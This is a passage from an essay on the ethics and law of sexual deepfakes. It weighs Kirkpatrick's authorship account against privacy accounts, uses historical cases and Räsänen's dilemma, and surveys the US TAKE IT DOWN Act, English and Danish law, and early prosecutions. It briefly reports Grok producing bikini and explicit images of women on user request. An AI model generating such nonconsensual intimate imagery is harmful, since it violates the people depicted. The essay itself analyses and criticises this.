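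Owens writes that a bare wronging is a wrong, but not because it goes against "any human interest". Kirkpatrick inserts "non-normative" in square brackets, so that a bare wronging can still go against an authority interest. A reviewer of Owens's book, in a piece also titled *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, takes "any human interest" to include normative interests.

The reviewer's version seems closer to the truth. A man who breaks his promise to you flouts your authority, but he doesn't reduce it. You still had the power to bind him, which is why you can blame him. Similarly, the man in the hairnet doesn't make you any less the owner of the bed. So an authority interest explains why it is good for people to have such rights, and the wrong is overriding the right.

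The reply to Sturino in Bollea's case had the same structure, so the control account and the Authority Interest View can agree about how interests and rights fit together. They disagree about which decisions belong to the person shown. For the control account, these are decisions about what other people find out. For Kirkpatrick, they include whether anyone may use software to turn her face or voice into performances she never gave. He calls this a right against "algorithmic conscription".

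His deeper reason for the right is our interest in *authorship*, in being the sole origin of the actions and performances that carry our identity. We deal with other people mostly through our faces and voices, and a deepfake makes a person seem to do things she did not choose to do. Kirkpatrick thinks that even someone who cares little about her public image has this interest. He treats distress and lost work as secondary wrongs that follow from the violation of authorship. He accepts that permission removes the wrong, as when a film star agrees to look younger on screen or someone who has lost the ability to speak has software recreate her voice.

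### A false impression of where the film came from

A defender of the control account can answer that the copy isn't wholly accurate, because it looks like a recording of the performer at work on a certain day but is a recording of somebody else. Kirkpatrick himself says, when discussing the legal wrong of putting someone in a false light, that an accurate deepfake can still mislead by appearing to document the event.

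This falsehood is fairly minor. The viewer is wrong about the file, but nearly everything he believes about the performer is true, including that she did the scene. The falsehood would matter more if the copier added something, such as a new release date or a claim that she had approved a second version. A label would remove the false impression, so if that impression is what wrongs her, a labelled copy does not wrong her.

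A more ambitious answer uses the appearance reading of Marmor, on which the right to privacy protects control over how one appears as well as what one reveals. A performer decides when, where and in whose production she appears, and the copier takes that decision from her by putting her in his. An opera singer made a similar complaint in 1890.

### Marion Manola's photograph

Marion Manola was playing a young man, in tights, in the comic opera *Castles in the Air* at the Broadway Theatre in New York. During a performance in June, a photographer in one of the boxes took her picture with a flash. According to Glancy (1989), in *Privacy and the Other Miss M*, Manola threw her mantle over her face and ran off the stage, then came back to finish the show. Within days she had an injunction against the photographer and Benjamin Stevens, the manager who had arranged the picture. Neither came to court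 to oppose it, and Glancy concludes that Stevens wanted the publicity more than the photograph.

Stevens argued that there was no difference between performing in tights and being photographed in them. Anyone who bought a ticket could see Manola's legs, and she had posed for studio portraits in the costume. She answered that her daughter, who was nine or ten and at a convent school, might see such pictures of her mother in shop windows.

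That December, Warren and Brandeis cited the case as one involving "the right of circulating portraits". It fits awkwardly with their rule that privacy ends when people publish the facts themselves. They may have relied on a qualification to that rule, that circulating something for a restricted purpose doesn't count as publishing it. A stage show for ticket holders is arguably restricted in that way.

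The control account explains Manola's case well. Her objection was about her relationship with her daughter and about who would see what, which makes it an excellent example for Rachels. But because the account focuses on who sees what, it does little to explain the performer's case in Kirkpatrick. If the copy is on the same website as the original, it reaches the same people, and a daughter could come across either just as easily.

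Another part of Manola's complaint applies better to the performer's deepfake. Currier (2025), in *Can We Still Recover the Right to Be Left Alone?*, a review of a book by the political theorist Lowry Pressly, reports Manola's claim that using the photograph "forced her to appear in places and circumstances against her will". Pressly thinks that early defenders of privacy worried less about information than about photography's power to make people act, in effect, without choosing to. He draws the same lesson from the case Paolo Pavesich won against an insurance company that had put his picture in an advertisement. This complaint doesn't depend on who sees the image. It is close to Kirkpatrick's, and it shows that lawyers and litigants once called being made to appear against one's will a breach of privacy.

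### Appearing without revealing

They may have been wrong to call it that. Bell (2025) argues in *Wronging Persons Through Photographs* that Marmor conflates two interests. She takes her terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. One interest is in controlling the boundary between front and back of house, and so what the audience sees at all. The other is in controlling the front itself, meaning the face, clothes and gestures with which we present ourselves. A lecturer who finds afterwards that she had lipstick on her teeth has lost some control over her front, but nobody has invaded her privacy.

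Bell thinks that people can wrong us by using our front without our consent, and that our front includes photographs in which we are recognisable. In the early 1900s Abigail Roberson found her studio portrait on 25,000 advertising posters for flour. Erno Nussenzweig discovered that a New York gallery was selling a picture of him for between $20,000 and $30,000. Philip-Lorca diCorcia had taken it with a long lens as Nussenzweig walked through Times Square. Both Roberson and Nussenzweig sued and lost. Neither picture revealed anything intimate, so Bell concludes that they were wronged but their privacy was not breached.

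On Bell's account, Kirkpatrick's performer has a complaint because the copier used her face for his own purposes without asking. But a defender of the control account who relies on this explanation has to give up the claim that her complaint is about privacy. Bell's principle is also very demanding, since it would count against diCorcia and most other street photographers, and against a tourist who takes a good portrait of a stranger.

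Marmor himself asks only for a reasonable amount of control. Bell quotes his warning that too much control over how we present ourselves would make manipulation and dishonesty easy. It's hard to say that an exact copy leaves the performer with less than a reasonable amount. She can no longer decide whether a second such film exists, but she has as much control as before over what anyone knows about her. Her loss therefore looks slight even on the appearance reading.

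### Changing the case

The verdict changes if the copier uses the same double and software to make a scene that the performer never did, perhaps one she has always refused to do. Viewers who are fooled will believe something false about her, and producers may expect her to agree to such a scene next time. Publishing one scene did not make public every scene she might have made. The control account, read loosely, applies to her as it did to Rana Ayyub, and her job makes no difference to that.

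Or suppose that she retired fifteen years ago and works in a bank. The old film is still online, and some of her colleagues know about it and don't care. Then an exact copy appears with a new date. The falsehood about the film's origin is no longer small, because it gives the impression that she has gone back to her old work, and her colleagues may start to treat her differently.

A third performer buys back the rights to her film and gets the websites to remove it, and the copier then re-creates it from a version he had saved. The accuracy of the copy makes things worse, because people who could not have found the film can now see how she really looked and what she did, which they can't learn anywhere else. Under Warren and Brandeis's rule, publication ends the right to privacy, so she would have no claim. That seems too strict, because how easily people can find something affects our relations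 with them even if it was once public. Pressly discusses a German man who had served his sentence for murdering two people on a yacht in the early 1980s. Decades later he sued *Der Spiegel* to have its articles about the conviction taken off the public internet, and a court accepted that easy access to them affected his ability to shape his own life. If a convicted murderer can reasonably object to such access, the performer surely can too.

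Finally, suppose she sells the film and the copier gives his version away. She loses money, which explains her objection without any appeal to privacy or authorship. Kirkpatrick mentions Hugo Zacchini, whose act was being fired from a cannon. A broadcaster televised the act without his permission, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court recognised his right to control its publicity, partly because performers need an incentive to put money into an act that people will pay to see.

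This last case can be compared with one in which a second man uses no double or software and uploads the original film to the same free site. Viewers see the same thing and the performer loses the same money, but only the first man has forged anything. Kirkpatrick can say that the second man also overrides her authority, since she never agreed to that audience. But he should think that the first man has done something further, and apparently serious. I suspect most people would find it hard to say which man had treated her worse. If so, forging the performance adds less to the wrong than Kirkpatrick supposes.

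### Denying that the exact copy wrongs anyone

In each of these variations, either the control account or some other obvious wrong can explain the complaint. Kirkpatrick is left with a narrow case, in which the film is current and easy to find, the copy is labelled, and nobody loses any money. A defender of the control account could deny that this copy wrongs the performer.

That view has some merit. The copy is a strange thing to make, because anyone who wanted to see the scene could watch the original. Readers are likely to imagine an unpleasant motive, such as spite, a grudge or a wish to have power over her. They may also reason that someone who can fake this scene could later fake her doing anything. Kirkpatrick says that it "seems" to him that the performer is wronged, and he doesn't test this on anyone else. He admits that intuitions about private fakes have reached a stalemate, and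 that would apply at least as well here.

On the other side, the copier could have asked her, and most people would think it at least odd that he went to so much trouble to put her in a sexual film without doing so. If she had refused, her consent to someone else's film would be a poor defense.

Räsänen offers some indirect support, doubting that many people think a sexual deepfake of a model on OnlyFans, a site where people sell their own videos, is less wrong than one of Giorgia Meloni. That sounds right, and it counts against the idea that people who publish sexual films of themselves have given up their claims. But a deepfake of a model would normally show a new scene, so someone could agree with Räsänen and still reject Kirkpatrick's verdict on an exact copy.

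Räsänen's main argument challenges people who accept OnlyFans but condemn sexual deepfakes. Alex makes a sexual deepfake of Bella and puts it online. Charlie does the same to Diane, but his video isn't sexual and might show her eating an apple. Most people think Alex has done something worse. Neither woman consented, so lack of consent can't explain the difference, which must have something to do with sex. But if sex is special, a private expression of love, then selling videos of it seems objectionable too. If sex isn't special, the fake of Bella should be no worse than the fake of Diane. Räsänen adapts this from an argument David Benatar made in 2002 about casual sex and rape, and doesn't say which of the two views we should give up.

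Räsänen considers several answers. One is that a fake is worse for a person who regards sex as special, just as making a vegetarian eat pork is wrong because of the vegetarian's beliefs. He objects that this would make it less wrong to rape someone who takes a casual view of sex. Another answer is that the fake damages the person's reputation. He replies that if there is nothing shameful about having sex on camera, the damage comes from other people's unfairness, and he thinks few people would say the fake was wrong only because of how others react to it.

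The dilemma depends on what "special" means, however. Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable and taking one from him is monstrous, whereas with a pen neither matters much. Nobody thinks that because kidneys matter so much, it must be wrong to give one away. Sex could be like that, in that it could matter a great deal who decides without there being only one proper reason for having it. Fiona Woollard makes a similar suggestion when she says that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen fairly complains that she doesn't explain why, and the explanation is harder for sex than for kidneys, which people need. But leaving the difference unexplained doesn't make her view inconsistent.

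Räsänen's pair of cases is a harder problem for Kirkpatrick. Alex and Charlie have both fed a woman's face into software to make a performance she never gave, so they have violated the same authority. The Authority Interest View doesn't explain why Alex's act is worse. Kirkpatrick can appeal to the harm that sexual fakes do, but he designed the performer's case so that the copy seems to do none. So he seems committed to saying that the copier wrongs the performer about as much as someone who made an exact deepfake of last night's news would wrong the newsreader.

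### Drawings, impersonators and twins

The Authority Interest View also must not forbid too much. Nobody needs permission to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph to explain the cut they want, paint a film star from a publicity picture as a hobby, or draw a cartoon of a minister looking ridiculous. Kirkpatrick relies on the distinction he drew for private drawings, between depicting someone through one's own skill and processing her features with software. He adds that a depiction is about the person and doesn't purport to be something she did.

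Impersonators fall between the two. In 1988 Bette Midler won an appeal over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice after she had refused to take part. Glancy compares Midler to Manola because both performers went to court to stop uses of their identities that they had refused. Four years later Tom Waits won a similar case, which Kirkpatrick cites, against a snack company. In both advertisements a trained singer imitated the voice without software, which ought to put them on the permitted side of Kirkpatrick's line, but Midler and Waits seem to have had a good complaint.

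Kirkpatrick could say that the advertisements purported to be performances by Midler and Waits. That is probably the right thing to say, but it makes the wrong depend on what listeners would take the performance to be. He insists that the wrong of a deepfake doesn't depend on anyone being confused.

A similar problem arises in the performer's case. Suppose the copier hires her identical twin, who consents, to re-enact the scene with her own face. The film looks exactly like the deepfake. If he presents it as the performer's work, he lies about her. If he says truthfully that it shows her sister, the performer may be upset, but she can't veto what her sister does with a face they share. Now suppose he instead uses software to put the performer's face on a double, and labels the film truthfully. Kirkpatrick says this copier wrongs the performer because he has used her features, not just features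 like hers.

The difference is real, and people may care about it. Gus Van Sant's 1998 film *Psycho* copied Alfred Hitchcock's almost shot for shot with a new cast. Janet Leigh, who starred in the original, could hardly have complained that Anne Heche played her part again. If Van Sant had put Leigh's face on Heche without asking, Leigh would have had grounds to complain, even with a notice in the credits. This example is the best case for Kirkpatrick's verdict because it involves no sex and no deception. It suggests that we think people have a say over this use of their faces.

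### Does "authority" explain the wrong?

Saying that the performer has authority over her image may only mean that others need her permission to use it. If so, it would be circular to cite her authority to explain why they need permission. Hume found a similar circle in the duties connected with property. Our motive for respecting these duties seems to be that it is right to do so, but something must first make it right.

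Owens answers that having the say is good for us in itself. This is a substantive claim, since philosophers who think we only want to predict each other's behaviour deny it. But it explains why people should have a say over some things, not which things. For example, nobody has a say over who likes them, or over who walks past their house admiring the roses.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, commenting on Ripstein's work, worried about applying ideas from the theory of the state to personal life. He asked whether a person's relationship to her limbs or her flat is really like a state's relationship to its institutions or territory. Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, gives a partial answer. He distinguishes an owner's authority over her things from a ruler's authority to tell people what to do, and thinks that only the ruler's threatens our liberty. The performer's authority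 over her likeness would have to be the owner's kind, which fits with Sturino's view that a likeness is a form of property. But the boundaries of a likeness are much less clear than those of a house.

Kirkpatrick appeals to authorship to draw the boundary. He argues that we have authority over performances that carry our identity because we have an interest in being the origin of what people take us to have done. This explains why someone who passes off a copy as genuine wrongs the performer. It explains a copy labelled as fake less well, since nobody who reads the label thinks she has done anything new. There, Kirkpatrick has to say that the film lays claim to her agency whatever its viewers think, which is less informative because it is much closer to the conclusion he set out to defend.

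Performers in the adult industry normally sign a release for each production, and this practice may help the performer more than the theory does. A release for one film doesn't cover the next, even if the director wants the same scene with the same partner. The practice makes clear what the performer has a say over without relying on a distinction between software and paint. It also fits Benn's view that making pornography of someone requires her consent each time. The copier has made a second film with the performer in it and has a release, at best, for the first.

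## A law that separates real images from fakes: the US TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main American federal statute on sexual deepfakes, became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish some intimate images online, with one offence for real images and another for realistic fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries". Neither offence covers what the person depicted has already chosen to show in public or for money, so the man who copies the performer's film frame by frame would probably commit no crime under the Act.

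### The two offences side by side

When the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor has to prove the following.

| | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone obtained or made the image | She did not consent to the publication |
| Earlier exposure | She had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting | Same |
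| Public concern | What is depicted is not a matter of public concern | Same |
| Harm | The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it | Same |
| Maximum sentence for publishing | 2 years | 2 years |
| Maximum sentence for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months |

The condition for authentic images depends on the circumstances in which the image was made. The guests in the South Korean motel had locked their doors, so they could reasonably expect that nobody was watching. This reasoning is close to Marmor's idea that people need a predictable environment to control what they reveal.

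That condition would make little sense for a fake, which doesn't record a private moment. If the maker started from a beach photograph that a woman had posted, she expected strangers to see it, so a prosecutor who had to prove an expectation of privacy would usually lose. For fakes, Congress instead made the offense depend on whether she had consented to publication. Benn's account also requires consent, but for making the image, whereas the Act requires it only for publishing.

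The Act's different tests for real images and fakes don't show that Congress considered a leak a breach of privacy and a fake some other kind of wrong. Drafters may choose a test because it is easier to apply, whatever they think the wrong is. Officials who enforce the Act describe deepfakes as violations of privacy too, though they may be speaking loosely. When prosecutors in New York charged two men over deepfakes in May 2026, an FBI official said that such conduct violated victims' "privacy, dignity, and security", according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

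The harm condition applies to both offences, so publishing an image that wrongs someone isn't a crime under the Act unless it harms her or was meant to. Suppose the woman in the office never learns that a fake of her is going round. If the man who sent it only thought it was funny, he didn't intend harm, and to convict him the prosecutor would have to show that the fake damaged her reputation.

### The duty to remove images

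The other half of the Act covers platforms, mainly websites and apps where the public can post. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The person shown must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state her good faith belief that she did not consent to its publication.

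This half of the Act treats a leaked recording and a deepfake the same way, and a removal request for either depends on consent. The person depicted doesn't have to show harm or an expectation of privacy, and the Act doesn't exclude what she once exposed voluntarily. So the performer could apparently get the exact copy taken down even though its maker had committed no crime. She could also ask a site to remove the original film if somebody had uploaded it without her agreement.

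Platforms risk a penalty for leaving an image up but are not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith, so their safest course is to remove whatever people complain about. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that critics worry someone could use a false complaint to suppress lawful speech.

The FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, shortly before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. In September it explained how to use the site in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC (2026) also warned a dozen companies that offer "nudify" tools that they seemed to be breaking the law by giving people no way to request removal, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not ban offering such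 tools.

### Prosecutions so far

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty on 7 April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images, and sent a fake video of one of them to her co-workers. On 8 September a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His sentence is a poor guide to how severely courts will treat deepfakes of adults, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material about children, and the forgery offence carries at most two years when the victim is an adult.

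Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that the woman who first went to the police could tell some of the images were fake, because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body wasn't like hers. This could have mattered at a trial, since under the Act a digital forgery must be one that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image. A co-worker who didn't know her body as well might have noticed nothing. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the images met the standard.

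The two men charged in New York are Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Prosecutors allege that Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, including actresses, singers and politicians. They allege that Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, including private individuals. Both men are presumed innocent.

In June the authorities used the Act to seize internet domains for the first time, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, CFake.

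All of these cases use the forgery offence, although Strahler also sent real images. In October, federal prosecutors in Virginia seized two domains connected with the sale of hacked nude images of young women and girls. The Justice Department's announcement, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), doesn't mention the Act.

### Ayyub's video and the people who forwarded it

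If Americans had made and posted the video of Rana Ayyub after May 2025, the forgery offence would fit what they did very well. Many viewers took the video for real, she hadn't consented to it or publicly exposed anything like what it showed, and it put her in hospital. The invented scene isn't a matter of public concern, even though her journalism is.

It is less clear whether the Act covers people who forwarded the video because they believed it was real. The forgery offence applies to someone who "knowingly" publishes a digital forgery, and American courts often read that word as covering the facts listed after it. If they do so here, a man who thought the video was a genuine leak did not knowingly publish a forgery. He can't be guilty of the other offence either, because the video was not authentic. He may therefore be guilty of neither, even though he intended to expose her and helped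 to ruin her year. A single offence covering both kinds of image would avoid this.

The woman whose body appeared in the video may also have a complaint. Under the Act, a person can be identifiable by a birthmark or another recognisable feature, so her face need not be visible. But if the original was a commercial film that she agreed to make, the exclusion for voluntary exposure would probably defeat her claim.

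### Fakes that nobody believes

Whether the offence covers the images of Taylor Swift depends on what "indistinguishable" means. One picture includes a character from *Sesame Street*, so a reasonable person can tell it from an authentic photograph, and it probably falls outside the offence. With most sexual fakes of celebrities, though, a viewer may be unable to see any flaw in the picture but still know from the caption or common sense that it is fake.

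The definition depends on how the image looks "when viewed as a whole". The more natural reading is that this means the picture itself, so a caption beneath it makes no difference. A defendant could reply that the whole includes a label printed across the image. The CFake case gives slight support to the natural reading. According to TechSpot, the site's landing page described its contents as retouched and altered photographs, and a judge still found probable cause to believe the site was breaking the law. But probable cause is a low standard, and nobody was there to argue for the site.

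American states differ on whether a deepfake must be deceptive for the law to apply. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, contrasts Pennsylvania, where a criminal forgery must be likely to deceive a reasonable person, with California, where the law can cover a realistic intimate image even if viewers don't think the events happened. Rothman thinks the law should treat whether the person authorised a deepfake and whether it deceives the public as separate questions, since an unauthorised deepfake may deceive no one and an authorised one may still deceive. Wells's argument about Swift is in effect only about deception.

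### Altered photographs and private files

The Act expressly includes images made by altering an authentic one, so starting from a public photograph does not protect the publisher. One of Hernandez's albums allegedly used innocent graduation pictures from a high school yearbook.

Even so, the Act would miss much of what happened on X. It borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, which includes only uncovered intimate parts and sexually explicit conduct, so a woman whom Grok put in a bikini has no claim under it. Where Grok's picture was explicit enough to qualify, it is unclear who published it. The user requested the picture, but the company's software made and posted it, and the Act doesn't define "publish". A court could still hold that the user published it through Grok.

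The Act does not cover the private fake in Öhman's example, because its maker shows it to nobody. He would commit an offence only if he threatened to publish it in order to intimidate or distress the woman it depicts.

### What has she already exposed?

The exclusion for voluntary exposure depends on the words "what is depicted". On a narrow reading, they refer to the particular scene. A new deepfake of a pornographic performer is then still a crime, however many films she has made, because she never exposed that scene. The exclusion would cover only something like an exact copy of a scene she did. On a wide reading, the words refer to her naked body or to her having sex. A performer would then lose the protection of the forgery offence as soon as she released her first film, and an actress who once did a nude scene might lose it too.

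The narrow reading is much fairer, and it gives the words a meaningful effect. It also makes the Act's application depend on an image's *content*, not its *provenance*, to use Kirkpatrick's terms. Under this reading, the criminal law would not help the performer who had her film removed from every website and then found that someone had re-created it, because the exclusion has no time limit.

Congress may not have thought about exact copies. The exclusion makes sense in the offence for authentic images, because without it people who shared a clip from a commercial film could be prosecuted. The same words also appear in the forgery offence, where they have almost no effect if read narrowly but would do considerable damage if read widely.

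### Suing instead of prosecuting

The Act does not clearly let victims sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that the 2022 law lets people sue over real images, but that it is unsettled whether they can sue over forgeries. Because the Act has separate offences for real images and forgeries, a court may infer that the 2022 law covers only real images. But the Act also defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the phrase the 2022 law uses, which could support reading that law to cover forgeries too.

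Otherwise a victim could try the four privacy torts, or civil wrongs, on Prosser's list. *Intrusion* covers the motel cameras and *public disclosure of private facts* covers Gawker's excerpt, but neither fits a fake well. *False light* means publicly giving a highly offensive false impression of someone. It fits Ayyub's video and perhaps an exact copy that passes for a recording, but not a fake that everyone knows is fake. Some states, including New York and Texas, don't allow lawsuits for false light. *Appropriation* of a likeness would work better against a site that makes money from fakes of Swift than against a man who posts one out of spite.

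Kirkpatrick argues that none of these captures what is wrong with a deepfake as such. That is right if the aim is to find a single wrong that all the cases share, but a victim needs only one tort that fits her own case. Prosser thought that the four torts protected different interests and had little in common besides the name. American lawyers have therefore long used "privacy" for being misrepresented or having one's face used, neither of which requires anyone to find anything out. Calling a sexual deepfake a breach of privacy is therefore ordinary legal English, but this usage does not support the control account, which holds only if "privacy" stands for one interest.

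### England and Denmark

England and Wales have gone further than the United States. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence to intentionally create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without her consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that she consents or has a reasonable excuse. Asking for such an image is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker meant to harm her or showed anyone the image, so the creation offence covers Öhman's case in principle, but the police could not learn of an image that only its maker can discover.

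Sharing is a separate offence in English law. It covers an image that shows, or appears to show, a person in an intimate state, and it depends on consent whether the image is real or fake. The man who forwarded Ayyub's video believing it was real might avoid liability under the American Act because of that belief, but not under the English offence.

Denmark's government took another approach in a bill it announced in the summer of 2025 and planned to introduce that autumn. The bill would add protection against deepfakes to copyright law, giving everyone an exclusive right over the release of realistic imitations of themselves until 50 years after their death. This right would cover an imitation of the performer regardless of what she had already shown. It would also cover non-sexual imitations, such as a fake of someone eating an apple.

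Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* criticises this approach. Copyright exists to create markets in which people sell permission, so the bill treats a deepfake as something to license. The piece argues that if the concern is privacy and reputation, the new rules belong in privacy law. Sturino, who defends a property right in one's likeness, would presumably welcome the bill. The criticism seems strongest for sexual deepfakes, since most victims want the image not to exist.

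### Free speech and proof

American and English law treat private fakes differently, but the difference need not reflect a moral disagreement about whether such fakes wrong anyone. Legislators also have to decide what courts can prove and what the state may punish. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not make it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home. Congress therefore had a reason to stop at publication, regardless of whether private fakes wrong the people they depict.

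The same goes for the condition about public concern, which the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* traces to free speech law. Bollea might well have failed to meet it, because a Florida appeal court had treated his affair as a matter of public concern, but Gawker may still have wronged him. Rothman suggests that similar worries about free speech may explain why some states require an intent to deceive.

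Minnesota has tried to ban "nudification" technology itself, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) considers the law far too broad and thinks xAI is probably right about it. He also thinks people should shun those who use the apps, which is consistent with his objection to the law.
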